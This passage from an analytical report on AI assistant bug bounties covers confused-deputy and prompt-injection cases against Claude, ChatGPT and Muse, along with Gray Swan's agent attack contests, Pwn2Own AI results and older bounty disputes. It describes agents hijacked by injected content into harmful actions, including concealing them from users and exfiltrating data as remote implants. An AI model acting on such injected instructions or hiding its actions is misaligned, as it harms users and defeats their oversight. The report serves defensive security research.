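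The opposing argument is that modern systems do not give every program the user's full powers. TCC is meant to limit programs that are already running, and browsers limit what each extension can do. An assistant app that accepts instructions from such a program lets it get around those limits. On this view, whether an attacker is already on the device matters much less than whether the flaw lets them do something they couldn't do before, which is the usual test for privilege escalation.

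The cases give different answers to that test:

| Case | What the hostile software could already do | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Mac | Run with limited rights, without access to files protected by TCC | Stored conversations and whatever the user had allowed ChatGPT to open |
| Archive Utility | Run with limited rights | Files the user had refused to share, and control over other apps' code |
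| Claude Dispatch | Read and operate the Claude website | Commands on the computer, and possibly on another one |
| Claude in Chrome | Run scripts on the Claude website | Actions in the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar |
| Claude Code with stolen keys | Run on a developer's machine and use the developer's credentials | A capable helper, and network traffic that looked normal |

The last case, a lab test by the security company Darktrace, fits the first argument best. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes the test. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already compromised a developer's machine and taken the developer's Claude credentials. They then turned Claude Code into a remotely controlled tool, which explored a simulated company network, found a working password and sent out a 1 GB file. All its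 instructions and results passed through Anthropic's servers, as they do in ordinary use.

Darktrace told Anthropic about the test as a courtesy and said that there was "no vulnerability to disclose". That seems right, because an attacker with the same access could have run the same commands without Claude. The agent saved the attacker effort and helped hide the theft, but it didn't break any access rule. The stolen key is the one doubtful point, because an ordinary Anthropic API key also opened the shared storage that carried the attacker's instructions, while another kind of credential did not. Darktrace's Tim Bazalgette called such choices trade-offs between capability and exposure. A maker could change them without accepting that they were flaws.

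The first argument, that the computer was already compromised, fits Dispatch worst. The hostile software in this attack is a browser extension, which the browser confines and which normally can't run commands on the computer. If the attack also works across devices, as Weizman believes, the second computer may have no malware on it, and the argument would make no sense there.

The severity of the Claude in Chrome flaw depends largely on the other extension's permissions. An extension that can only run on the Claude website gains a great deal from the attack, while one that the user has allowed to read every website gains little, because it can already open Gmail without Claude. LayerX's claim that an extension needed few or no special permissions is therefore more important than its list of stolen files and emails. A reviewer who tested the attack with a highly privileged extension could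 wrongly conclude that the flaw was harmless.

For ChatGPT on the Mac, the second argument is stronger. Malware could ask the user for access to their files, but the user would see a request from an unfamiliar program and could refuse. A request through ChatGPT might produce no prompt. However, an assistant's own checks depend on the security of macOS. Until Apple repaired Archive Utility in March 2026, a malicious program could replace the code of other installed apps. Even a perfect check inside an assistant would have been of little use if an attacker could replace the assistant. Apple and the makers of assistants both need to fix their own flaws, though either could cite the other's as a reason not to.

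The companies in these disputes rarely relied on the first argument themselves. OpenAI and Apple fixed flaws that only local software could exploit, and Anthropic accepted the Dispatch report as valid. This suggests that makers expect at least some attacks from software already on the device, although they often pay little for reports of them.

### Did the user approve it?

Companies also reject or downgrade reports because the user agreed to what happened. This is reasonable because an agent is useful only if people can give it permission to act, and no company could run a bounty that counted every regretted permission as a flaw. The Muse flaw that Meta downgraded worked only if the victim chose "allow" beside a security notice, which is a fairly strong form of approval.

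In the Dispatch test, by contrast, a script clicked Claude's approval buttons, and no person approved anything. Weizman argues that being signed in to a website does not prove that the user authorised a command on their computer. A signed-in session identifies an account, and anything that can operate the page can use that session. Tymshare's system had a similar weakness because it checked only the compiler's permission.

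The first Manifold flaw was less severe when the user had to give real approval. In the default mode of Claude in Chrome, a fake click could start a task that reads Gmail, but the user still had to approve the reading in a separate box, according to The Hacker News (2026). Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in that mode and 9.6 in the "Act without asking" mode, where the task ran silently. Techlicious writes that the two Manifold flaws together could avoid prompts altogether, since the second skipped the normal permission checks.

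Someone who chooses "Act without asking" has agreed to let Claude carry out their own requests without stopping, but not requests from another extension. The setting makes the flaw more dangerous and doesn't excuse it. Anthropic reasons that people who let Claude Code edit files without asking have accepted the risk, but it did not make that argument in its reported answer about this flaw. It said only that it already knew about the fake click.

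Approval can also be genuine but badly informed. LayerX's researchers changed buttons and hid warnings on web pages so that a risky action could look safe to Claude, and they reported that repeated approval requests could weaken some of its safeguards. Users who get many requests may also stop reading them. In the calendar attack, the user had only installed an extension that could run commands and later typed a vague request about their appointments, which hardly amounts to approving a stranger's code.

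An approval is good evidence only if the request names the action and appears where the attacker can't alter or answer it. Anthropic could have met the second condition for Dispatch by accepting approvals only in the phone app, which a browser extension can't control. People who started a task from a browser would then have had to approve it on their phone. Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions would need a similar change if Weizman can show that the same attack works there.

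## What experiments and paid attack contests find

When a company rejects a report, outsiders can't tell how often the attack would have worked. The organisers of public contests define success themselves, and some publish how many attempts failed. The security company Gray Swan AI has twice paid the public to attack AI agents. Pwn2Own, a long-running contest in breaking ordinary software, added AI products in 2025.

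### Paying the public to attack agents

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan invited anyone to attack agents built on 22 language models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the contest. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, some rules and simulated tools. Participants had to make the agent break a rule, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records, and did not know which company's model they were attacking. An automated judge assessed the results, and participants could appeal to human experts. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number and speed of successes, with extra money for being the first to break an agent.

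Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts and broke every model repeatedly. Over 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The organisers' main measure, successes divided by user sessions, was 12.7%, presumably higher because a session could contain several attempts. By that measure, direct attacks, in which the participant typed to the agent, succeeded 5.7% of the time. Indirect attacks, in which the instruction was in material the agent read, succeeded 27.1% of the time, and 36.8% when the goal was a forbidden action.

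Many of the direct attacks would earn no bounty. In one scenario, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14 and was not supposed to sell them a gun. A participant who got it to make the sale had only jailbroken it in their own session. The attack on medical records is different because the agent is a confused deputy that gives one patient access to another's file through its own permissions. The indirect attacks are closest to what Google, Meta and OpenAI pay for, and they also worked best.

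Gray Swan's next contest consisted only of indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, for $40,000 in prizes. The attacker controlled part of one email, file, web page or similar source. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out a specific harmful action in a single turn and, in most scenarios, also concealed this from the user in its final reply. For example, one attack required an agent checking for urgent mail to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

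Of the attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the paper's co-authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the contest. Participants again didn't know which model was which, so they could not have deliberately favoured one.

### What the percentages mean

The attack success rates of 27.1% in one contest and at most 8.5% in the next are not directly comparable, so they don't show that agents became much safer. The earlier figure counts sessions, while the later one counts attempts. The later contest also usually required concealment, which lowers the rate considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, and its reply also met the contest's conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply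 met the conditions in 23.7% of the cases where it carried out the action, so it must have carried out the action about 2% of the time.

Most bounties for stolen data don't require the assistant to hide the theft in its reply, so the attack success rates relevant to them are probably two to four times the published ones. Google's abuse rules of March 2025 were an exception because they required injections that the victim could not see.

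Running the same attacks against two models gives a fairer comparison. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and retried them on every model. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison still favours the newer model, because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none against Gemini 3 Pro.

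An average can also hide large differences between scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, so a rate of 0.5% means about 60 successes. If each success had been equally likely to occur in any of the 37 scenarios in the main results, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one, but only 13 did. The model was therefore much weaker than its average in some scenarios and stronger in others, although participants may have tried some scenarios more often. A maker could use such results to decide where to require confirmation from the user.

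The attackers saw the whole conversation, knew exactly which action to cause and could try again immediately. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks completed in one turn. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant would know much less. But attackers outside the contest could still succeed more often, because the contest excluded attacks that develop over several turns and a criminal group may have more time and money than the participants.

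Neither contest measured how often attackers target agents in real life. For software in general, attackers use far fewer flaws than people find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026) cites Google figures showing that disclosures roughly doubled from January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The number of exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. These figures mostly concern conventional flaws, and a prompt injection may take much less effort to use once someone has found it.

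### Agents that operate a screen

In eight of the scenarios in Gray Swan's second contest, the agent looked at screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard to work in simple web interfaces for moderating content, making bookings or approving requests. The attacker's text appeared in places such as a sidebar or an advert. A successful attack is privilege escalation, like the game that reads a user's messages through an assistant, because the agent has the right to approve requests in a company's system and an outsider who buys an advert does not.

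Attacks succeeded 3.13% of the time against agents that operated a computer through its screen, compared with 4.82% against agents that called tools directly and 2.51% against coding agents. But both the most and the least resistant models were more vulnerable when using a screen than when calling tools. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.1% of the time with a screen and 0.6% with tools, while those on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% and 8.9% of the time.

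The contest tested models in simulated environments, so it can't show how many of the attacks would have got past safeguards like Chrome's User Alignment Critic. Such safeguards are still necessary, because an attacker with similar knowledge would need about six attempts on average to succeed against a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro running in a browser with no other protection. This result also supports Google's decision to pay for breaches of the agent's boundaries instead of for every page that influences the model.

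### The price of an injection

The earlier contest paid less than $3 in prizes per successful attack, and the later one less than $5. Meta paid $90,000 for a single web page that made Muse act against its user. Part of the gap arises because participants had motives other than money, since many would have won little or nothing. The results also differ in kind, because a contest success required only a simulated tool call, while the attack on Muse got past the safeguards of a finished product.

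A maker has little reason to pay thousands of dollars for an injection that works on a bare model if such injections are this cheap. One participant in the 2026 contest found a template that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A bounty that paid for each wording could have rewarded this idea dozens of times. Attacks that imitated the markers around messages, or the messages themselves, also transferred unusually well between models. The page that fooled Muse used a similar idea. These results support Meta's approach of paying for the idea and generating the variations itself.

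OpenAI's requirement that an injection work at least half the time is harder to defend. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally worked against, at least half worked again. That could mean some attacks always work and others almost never do, or that most work about half the time. If most work about half the time, many real weaknesses would be close to OpenAI's threshold, and whether a researcher got paid would depend on luck.

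Finding one successful attack took about 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 but about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the earlier inequality, p is therefore much lower for Claude, so Anthropic would have to offer a larger reward to make a search worthwhile. Yet Anthropic's main bounty has no specific reward for prompt injection, while Google offers up to $20,000 for a rogue action.

Anthropic has also paid for information about prompt injection by sponsoring research on it. Gray Swan gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models. A company may therefore exclude injections from its bounty even though it expects them, because it has found a cheaper way to collect examples. The scope of a bounty doesn't show this spending.

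### AI products at Pwn2Own

Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys software flaws from researchers and passes them to the makers, runs the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Contestants prepare an attack in advance and have 30 minutes to make it work on stage. Trend Micro lists six targets in the first AI category, at Berlin in 2025, and none was an assistant. Three were databases (Chroma, Redis and Postgres pgvector) and three were products for running models (Ollama and NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server and Container Toolkit). AI attacks earned $140,000 of the $1,078,750 in prizes, or 13%, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn Over $1 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025).

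In May 2026, Pwn2Own Berlin divided AI into four categories with 13 targets and included coding agents for the first time. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) required attacks on coding agents to start from content the contestant controlled, such as a web page, code repository or media file, and to reach the agent through a common use. The rules excluded jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary, attacks that needed the agent to run in an unsafe mode or without permission checks, and misleading displays unless they concerned a permission prompt.

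These exclusions resemble those of the makers' bounties, so Pwn2Own is only a partly independent check on what companies choose to accept. It does provide an independent price and a public result for each attempt. The table combines the three daily reports in Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. A flaw is "known" if the maker or an earlier contestant had already found it, or if it was already public.

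| Category | Products attacked | Wins with new flaws only | Wins involving a known flaw | Failed attempts | Highest award | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Codex, Cursor, Claude Code, Claude Desktop | 5 | 5 | 1 | $40,000 | $205,000 |
| Local inference (running models on one's own computer) | LiteLLM, LM Studio, Ollama | 3 | 3 | 0 | $40,000 | $153,750 |
| NVIDIA products | Container Toolkit, Megatron Bridge | 5 | 1 | 1 | $50,000 | $117,500 |
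| AI databases | Chroma, Oracle Autonomous AI Database | 1 | 0 | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Contestants succeeded in 23 of 26 attempts on AI products. That rate is not comparable to the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, because people normally enter Pwn2Own only when they already have an attack that seems to work. The organisers also had more applicants than places and had to be selective about whom to admit, and more contestants than expected withdrew, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). A product that nobody attacked may be secure, or its prize may have been too low for the work involved.

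The published results include at least one type of flaw for 11 of the 23 wins, and all 11 involved conventional software flaws, such as a path that led outside the permitted folder or input that a program ran as code. OpenNET's *На соревновании Pwn2Own в Берлине продемонстрированы взломы RHEL, Windows 11 и AI-агентов* (2026) is the source for one of these, a memory error in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. At least 48% of the wins therefore relied on conventional flaws, and the true share may be much higher.

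This count is least certain for the coding agents, because the results give a flaw type for only two of the ten wins against them. One contestant exploited Codex's failure to neutralise control characters in its input, and another abused what Childs calls an "external control". Either attack could still have involved prompt injection, because text in a malicious repository could steer the model towards a conventional flaw of this kind.

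Trend Micro traces the weaknesses in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to two shared causes. The agents rely on developer tools that can do more than is safe for an agent, and they ask users to accept risks they may be unable to judge. The contest rules excluded modes without permission checks, so these attacks worked with the ordinary protections on. This weakens the argument that a user who approves an action has accepted responsibility for it. The contest did not test the narrower case that Anthropic excludes, in which a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking.

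### Flaws that several people find

Bounty programmes rarely tell the public how often researchers find the same flaw. Pwn2Own, which pays less for duplicates, does report the overlap. Five of the ten successful attacks on coding agents involved a known flaw, including all four on Anthropic's products. One of those four was on Claude Desktop, the only general assistant app anyone attacked. Childs reports that the attack earned $10,000. The other three, on Claude Code, earned $20,000 each.

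Anthropic's own bounty would probably have paid nothing for most of these. The overlap makes Anthropic's claims to have already known about other researchers' findings more believable. It also suggests that leaving known flaws unrepaired is risky, because attackers can search in the same places. Contestants' methods may have made overlap more likely. Trend Micro's analyst found that everyone he spoke to had used a language model at some stage, many to look for flaws.

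### How prizes direct the effort

Attacks on AI products earned about 38% of the prize money at the 2026 Berlin contest, almost three times their share a year earlier. The number of AI targets had more than doubled, so the increase is poor evidence that attackers had become more interested in them. Sponsors also influence what researchers look at. Funding from Amazon's cloud business let the organisers raise the reward for attacking its product Firecracker. NVIDIA also sponsored the event and brought its own category, according to TrendAI (2026), Trend Micro's business security division.

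The organisers offered an extra $50,000 for making Microsoft's Copilot leak data or take an action, but only as an add-on to a successful attack on an Office application. The results list no attempts on Office, so Copilot's absence from the winners shows only that nobody tried this combination on stage.

Another Pwn2Own took place in Ireland in October 2026. After the rush of entries in Berlin, the organisers capped entries at 80 and admitted only people who had earned at least $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative, plus up to ten newcomers (Childs 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*). Contestants earned $1,262,000 for 98 flaws (Heute, *Hacker knacken Handys und kassieren 1,2 Millionen*). Attacks on Google's Pixel 10 phone brought in $560,000 of that (Kovacs 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*).

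On the first day, one team exploited Codex through a single flaw in how it handled a command's arguments. Another team combined five flaws to break Oracle's AI database, which had withstood the only attempt in Berlin five months earlier. A different team had prepared a better attack, and the product had probably not become weaker in between, so one failed attempt on stage is very weak evidence that a product is secure.

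Even so, flaws shown at contests can later appear in real attacks. Childs notes that attackers went on to use the Microsoft SharePoint flaws that contestants had shown in Berlin in 2025. The Zero Day Initiative also said it chose its server targets partly because criminals and governments were known to attack them, so its $200,000 prize for Microsoft Exchange is better evidence of expected attacks than most bounty amounts are.

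### Servers and local programs

The Pwn2Own results fit the high rewards that Meta and OpenAI offer for conventional flaws. The largest award in Muse's programme was also for a conventional server flaw. But Pwn2Own contestants attacked software that anyone can install, such as LiteLLM, not the live servers where Meta and OpenAI store users' conversations, so the companies' own programmes remain the main source of evidence about those servers.

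Pwn2Own's payouts differ more clearly from OpenAI's. The first team to break Codex in May 2026 earned $40,000 for an attack that began with material an outsider could supply. At that time, OpenAI's safety bounty offered at most $7,500 for a prompt injection. The contest required a vulnerability in the agent and a working attack on stage, so the two payouts were not for exactly the same thing. OpenAI's increase in November brought its payout for a critical flaw in Codex much closer to the contest's.

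None of these contests tested whether the low rewards for local attackers are justified. Pwn2Own has a category for programs already running on the victim's computer, and the first successful attack on Windows 11 in that category earned $30,000 in May. But the rules require a flaw in the kernel, so a game that used an assistant to read someone's messages would not qualify, however much data it obtained. It would not fit the coding-agent category either, because those attacks must begin with outside content. In Gray Swan's contests, attackers controlled only text, either in the chat or in material the agent read.

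The evidence about local attacks on assistants comes from individual researchers, who choose their own targets and publish mostly when they succeed. Wardle found flaws that allow these attacks in both ChatGPT and Muse, but nobody has published how many assistant apps would resist the same methods. A researcher could test this by installing twenty assistants on a Mac, granting each the same permissions and counting how many carry out commands from a program without those permissions.

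## Lessons from earlier software with broad system access

Game launchers, virus scanners and video-calling apps had broad powers over people's computers long before AI assistants did. Their makers also had to decide whether to reward reports of attacks by a program already on the computer, and several publicly changed their position.

### Steam and the local attacker

Steam, Valve's shop and launcher for PC games, installs a background service on Windows that runs with system rights, far above those of an ordinary user. In June 2019 the researcher Vasily Kravets found that any user could start this service, and that on starting it gave every user full control over certain entries in the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. If an attacker turned one of those entries into a link to another part of the registry, the service gave users control over that part instead. Kravets used this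 to make the Windows Installer service run his own program with full control of the computer, as he explains in amonitoring.ru's *Steam Windows Client Local Privilege Escalation 0day*. Steam's service had the same flaw as Tymshare's compiler, because it used its own permission on a target someone else had chosen.

Kravets thought it ironic that a launcher designed to run other people's programs let any of them take over the machine. A free game by an unknown developer could have done so, much as the game in the first example accesses a user's messages through an assistant.

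Kravets reported the flaw on 15 June through HackerOne, whose staff reviewed reports before Valve saw them. They closed his report the next day under a rule excluding attacks that need "the ability to drop files in arbitrary locations". Kravets objected that his attack involved no file operation. A second reviewer reproduced the attack and passed the report on, but on 20 July a third closed it again and added that the attack required physical access to the device. Kravets said that he would publish after 30 July. A HackerOne employee forbade him to do so on 2 August, and he published on 7 August.

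Valve released a fix to all users on 13 August, and within two days another researcher had found a way around it. Valve had meanwhile banned Kravets from its programme. Kravets found a second route to the same rights and published that too, on 20 August according to The Next Web (2019). Valve then changed its rules and repaired the client. By 27 August it had lifted the ban and paid him, according to his updates to amonitoring.ru's *One more Steam Windows Client Local Privilege Escalation 0day*.

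HackerOne keeps dated copies of Valve's programme rules, which make it possible to check what the rule was at each point:

| Version | Attacks by software already on the computer |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2018 | No specific exclusion |
| 19 February 2019 | Out of scope if they need the ability to drop files anywhere on the user's disk |
| 25 July 2019 | Unchanged |
| 22 August 2019 | Out of scope if Steam only runs the malware's content with the user's own rights; in scope if malware gains higher rights through Steam without an administrator's password or a confirmed Windows prompt |
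| 2 May 2025 | Essentially the same as in August 2019 |

Valve told The Register (*Steam cleaned of zero-day security holes after Valve turned off*, 2019) that it had only meant to exclude cases where Steam launches already installed malware with the user's own rights. It blamed "misinterpretation of the rules" for the rest. The wording of the rules partly supports Valve, since an attack on registry permissions doesn't require dropping files, and running a program isn't physical access. Kravets suspected that Valve had narrowed the scope specifically to exclude privilege escalation. The exclusion was new that year, but it was already four months old when he reported, so it wasn't a response to him.

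Still, Valve's explanation doesn't account for everything. Five days after the second rejection, Valve revised its rules on games but left the exclusion unchanged. On the day Kravets published, HackerOne reopened his report but told him that Valve would not fix something it had "determined to be N/A". Another researcher, Matt Nelson, said he had found the same flaw. RACK911 Labs' *Steam (macOS)* describes a similar flaw on the Mac, where an unprivileged user could take over another user's home folder through Steam, and calls reporting it a "terrible experience".

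Valve said the programme had paid over $675,000 for roughly 500 issues in two years, about $1,350 each, so it was generally willing to pay researchers. But for privilege escalation, the reviewers' reading of one line had reduced q, the chance that a report is accepted, to almost zero, and no reward could have made up for that. In May 2020, Valve also raised its rewards for flaws in Steam to $2,500 for high-severity flaws and $7,500 for critical ones, from minimums of $500 and $1,500.

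The new rule is a good model for assistant apps because it depends on what the malware gains. An assistant's maker could accept any report in which another program uses the assistant to reach data or take actions that the operating system would have denied it, unless the user agreed. Wardle's attack on ChatGPT for Mac would easily qualify. The rule would achieve less on a Windows computer where every program can already read the user's documents. It also relies on a person answering the prompt, but in the Claude Dispatch test a script pressed the approval buttons.

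Since October 2018, Valve's rules have said that it will not consent to the disclosure of certain rejected reports. At first this applied if a report was out of scope and Valve had taken no corrective action. In February 2019 Valve changed "and" to "or", so that either condition was enough, and this wording was still in place in 2025. A researcher who thinks a reviewer has misread the scope therefore can't say so publicly without breaking the rules, even though such a breach led Valve to correct the Steam rule.

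### User Account Control

Valve's new rule treats a User Account Control prompt as the boundary between what malware may and may not do, but Microsoft itself doesn't defend that boundary. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft explained in 2007, soon after the feature appeared in Windows Vista, that these prompts were a convenience and not a security boundary. When an administrator approves a prompt, the approved program runs in the same account as the administrator's other open programs. It shares files and settings with programs that have fewer rights, and those programs can influence it in many ways.

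Windows 7 let some of Microsoft's own programs gain administrator rights without a prompt, because users had complained about the number of prompts. Malware could exploit these programs as confused deputies, tricking them into using their rights on its behalf. A public collection called UACMe documents dozens of techniques for doing this, and criminals have built such techniques into ordinary malware for years.

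Microsoft neither paid for techniques that bypassed User Account Control nor promised to fix them, so researchers had little reason to report them privately, and many published them instead. The attacks were common, but they did not show up in Microsoft's bounty payments. They were also so hard to stop one at a time that a bounty would have paid for a long list of variations on one design weakness. Several makers of AI assistants now give a similar reason for not paying for each new wording of a prompt injection.

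In 2024 Microsoft announced a redesign called Administrator Protection. Approved programs run in a separate, hidden account dedicated to this purpose, and Microsoft said it would treat the separation as a security boundary and fix flaws in it. James Forshaw of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, examined the feature before its release and found nine ways past it, which Microsoft fixed. Several resulted from how User Account Control had always worked. The redesign has also caused compatibility problems, including one with an application that led Microsoft to turn the feature off temporarily in December 2025. Microsoft's commitment to fix flaws doesn't guarantee a bounty for reporting them, because it decides the two separately for each kind of protection.

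Microsoft could make the promise only after it had built a separation worth defending. For assistants, that favours paying for failures in the parts meant to keep working when the model fails, such as Muse's Sentinel or the site restrictions in Chrome. Experience with User Account Control suggests that makers shouldn't wait for the separation to be perfect before inviting reports, since fixing nine bypasses before release costs much less than fixing nine afterwards.

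### Antivirus software

A virus scanner has to open files that may come from an attacker, and for years many scanners did this with the highest rights on the computer. In 2015 and 2016, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero reported serious flaws in products from Kaspersky, Avast, Trend Micro, Symantec and other companies. Symantec's scanner unpacked compressed programs inside the Windows kernel, and a memory error in that code let an attacker take over a computer by emailing the user a file. The user didn't have to open the email, because the scanner had already unpacked the file to check it.

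An assistant that reads the day's mail is in a similar position. Both products are exposed by doing their job, so telling users to be careful about what they open doesn't help much.

Antivirus makers could limit the damage from flaws by sandboxing their scanners, but sandboxing only partly protects assistants. The code that reads a suspicious file needs very few rights because it only has to judge whether the file is dangerous. In 2017, Ormandy and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich found a flaw in Microsoft's own scanner that let a malicious file take over the system, and in 2018 Microsoft made it possible to run that scanner in a sandbox. An attacker who takes over a sandboxed scanner can make it misjudge files but needs a second flaw to do more. A maker can sandbox an assistant too, as Meta did, but people want an assistant to do more than judge files. If it is allowed to send mail from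 inside the sandbox, an attacker who controls what it reads can use it to send mail too.

The bounties came partly in response to such findings. Kaspersky opened a public programme with HackerOne in August 2016, which covered local privilege escalation as well as remote attacks. In 2018 it raised the maximum to $100,000, for an attack that used the product's update channel to run hidden code with high privileges. By then the American government had banned Kaspersky's software from its own computers over fears of Russian influence. Kaspersky raised the bounty largely as part of a campaign to regain customers' trust, so the amount did not simply reflect how likely it thought such an attack was.

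Project Zero's researchers are salaried and look for flaws without expecting a bounty, so the antivirus makers learned about a whole class of flaw from people their reward lists could hardly have influenced. Wardle's work on ChatGPT and Muse is similar. An assistant maker that heard only from bounty hunters would be relying on its own reward list to steer them to the right flaws.

### Zoom and the secrecy clause

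Zoom's Mac app installed a small web server on the user's computer that any website could contact. In July 2019 the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh showed that a web page could use it to put a visitor into a video call, with the camera on if the user had kept the default setting. The server remained after a user deleted Zoom and could reinstall the app. Zoom had added the server to spare users an extra click after Safari began asking them to confirm before a page opened an app.

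Leitschuh had reported the flaw in March. Zoom offered him a reward through its private bounty programme, but the terms would have kept him from publishing even after the flaw was fixed. He declined and published after the customary 90 days. Zoom initially defended the server, but removed it a day later as criticism spread. Apple also released a silent update that deleted the server from Macs, including those whose owners no longer had Zoom. Zoom promised a public programme for reporting flaws.

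In the earlier inequality, a secrecy clause lowers R, because a researcher who can't publish loses the reputation a finding would otherwise bring. For Leitschuh, that loss apparently outweighed the money. The clause is also likely to drive away the people who most want a flaw fixed, since the threat of publication is their only way to hurry the maker.

Makers of assistants have a better argument for secrecy than Zoom had. Zoom could remove its server in a day, while a published prompt injection may keep working against some versions of a model for months. This makes it easier to understand why Anthropic requires a non-disclosure agreement for its model safety bounty. But secrecy also makes it harder for users to protect themselves. Zoom's users could change a camera setting once they knew about the flaw, and an assistant's users could withdraw a permission if they knew that strangers could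 misuse it through emails. Permanent secrecy mainly serves the maker, but a fixed period of secrecy would serve both makers and users fairly well.

Apple's silent update shows that operating system makers sometimes fix other companies' mistakes. Apple doesn't pay researchers to find such mistakes, but Google did for seven years.

### Google Play's bounty for other companies' apps

Google opened the Google Play Security Reward Program in October 2017 to encourage research into popular Android apps, most of them made by other companies. A researcher reported a flaw to the app's developer and could claim a reward from Google once the developer had fixed it (Google, 2017). The reward was in addition to anything the developer paid. HackerOne, which ran the programme with Google, published a guide recommending that developers respond within two days and fix the flaw within thirty, though neither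 was compulsory.

Google Play's bug bounty programme originally excluded any flaw that depended on another app being installed, according to the rules reproduced in BetaNews' *Android hackers*. This ruled out the attack most relevant here, in which one app exploits another's permissions. Google later reversed the exclusion. A copy of the rules from early 2020, in FireBounty's *Google Play Security Reward Program*, offers $3,000 for making an app do something security-relevant that "the sending app doesn't have permission to do". One example is an app without permission to send text messages that gets another app to send one. This is nearly the definition of a confused deputy attack, and Google wrote it well before people had AI assistants on their phones.

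The reward did not last in that form. In March 2020 Google replaced its list with a table based on the attacker's starting point, the same four columns that it later used for its own apps:

| What the attacker needs | Running code | Stealing sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the user | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| The user follows a link | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| The user installs a malicious app, or has changed the victim app's default settings | $4,000 | $1,000 |
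| A position on the same network | $1,000 | $500 |

The reward for data theft by a malicious app fell by two-thirds from $3,000. Google removed the category for borrowed permissions, and a researcher now had to show that the attack stole data or ran code. Google also stopped paying for cases in which a malicious app used another app to gain access to the phone's shared storage, a very common permission. It had already cut the reward to $500 for several flaws that it knew to be widespread, such as apps that mishandled malicious links. The reward was low because there were many of these flaws and Google considered them minor, but it published them as known issues and said they were still worth fixing.

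The programme grew mainly through changes of scope. On 29 August 2019 Google extended it to every app with at least 100 million installs, even if the developer had no bounty and had never asked to take part, as announced by Bacchus, Porst and Mutchler (2019), in *Expanding bug bounties on Google Play*. Until then it had covered eight leading apps, according to Engadget (2020). The monthly averages below come from totals that Google gave at different times:

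| Period | Paid | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 to June 2019 | About $190,000 | $9,000 |
| July and August 2019, after increases in scope and rewards | $75,500 | $38,000 |
| September to December 2019, with all very popular apps included | About $575,000 | $144,000 |
| 2020 | At most $270,000 | $22,500 |
| 2021 | About $500,000 | $42,000 |

The 2020 figure is a maximum because 9to5Google gives a combined sum for this programme and a smaller programme on data misuse. The 2021 figure comes from The Record's *Google awarded $8.7 million to security researchers in 2021*.

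Payments nearly quadrupled when Google included all very popular apps. Some of the increase probably came from a backlog, since researchers could claim rewards for flaws that developers had repaired in the previous 90 days. The fall in 2020 looks like the decline that Maillart and colleagues found in ageing programmes, but Google had also just cut several rewards, and the two effects are indistinguishable in the totals.

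Google used the bounty reports to write automatic checks, which it ran on every app in its store, and it told other developers if their apps had the same flaw. Bacchus and colleagues wrote that these checks had helped over 30,000 developers fix more than 75,000 apps in 2018, and that Google kept the affected versions from users until the flaws were fixed. They did not say how many of those fixes began with a bounty report. Even if the share was small, a single $3,000 report may have led to fixes in hundreds of apps, which a bounty run by one developer could not have achieved.

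Google closed its Play Store security reward programme on 31 August 2024. It told researchers this was mainly because Android had become more secure and they were reporting fewer flaws. In Android Central's *Google is ending the Play Store security reward program*, a spokesman also said the programme had been meant to encourage developers to set up their own and had "achieved its goal".

The number of reports alone is weak support for the first reason. Reports also fall when rewards fall, when a programme ages or when a company classes more flaws as already known, and at least two of these had happened. Sean Pesce, a researcher who had taken part, said in CyberScoop's *Google to wind down app store bug bounty* that he had relatively quickly found many serious flaws in apps with over 100 million downloads. Most required the victim to click one link. His account suggests there was more than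 a little to find, although he had a financial interest in the programme and one skilled person's success doesn't show how many flaws were left. Google didn't answer when CyberScoop asked why it could not continue the programme with fewer staff.

The second reason is more plausible. Pesce partly agreed with it, saying that other companies don't usually pay for flaws in products they didn't make. Mathias Payer, a computer security researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, said that Google earns a lot from its store and was protecting its customers, but that large companies that sell apps there could pay for their own bounties.

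### A platform bounty for assistants

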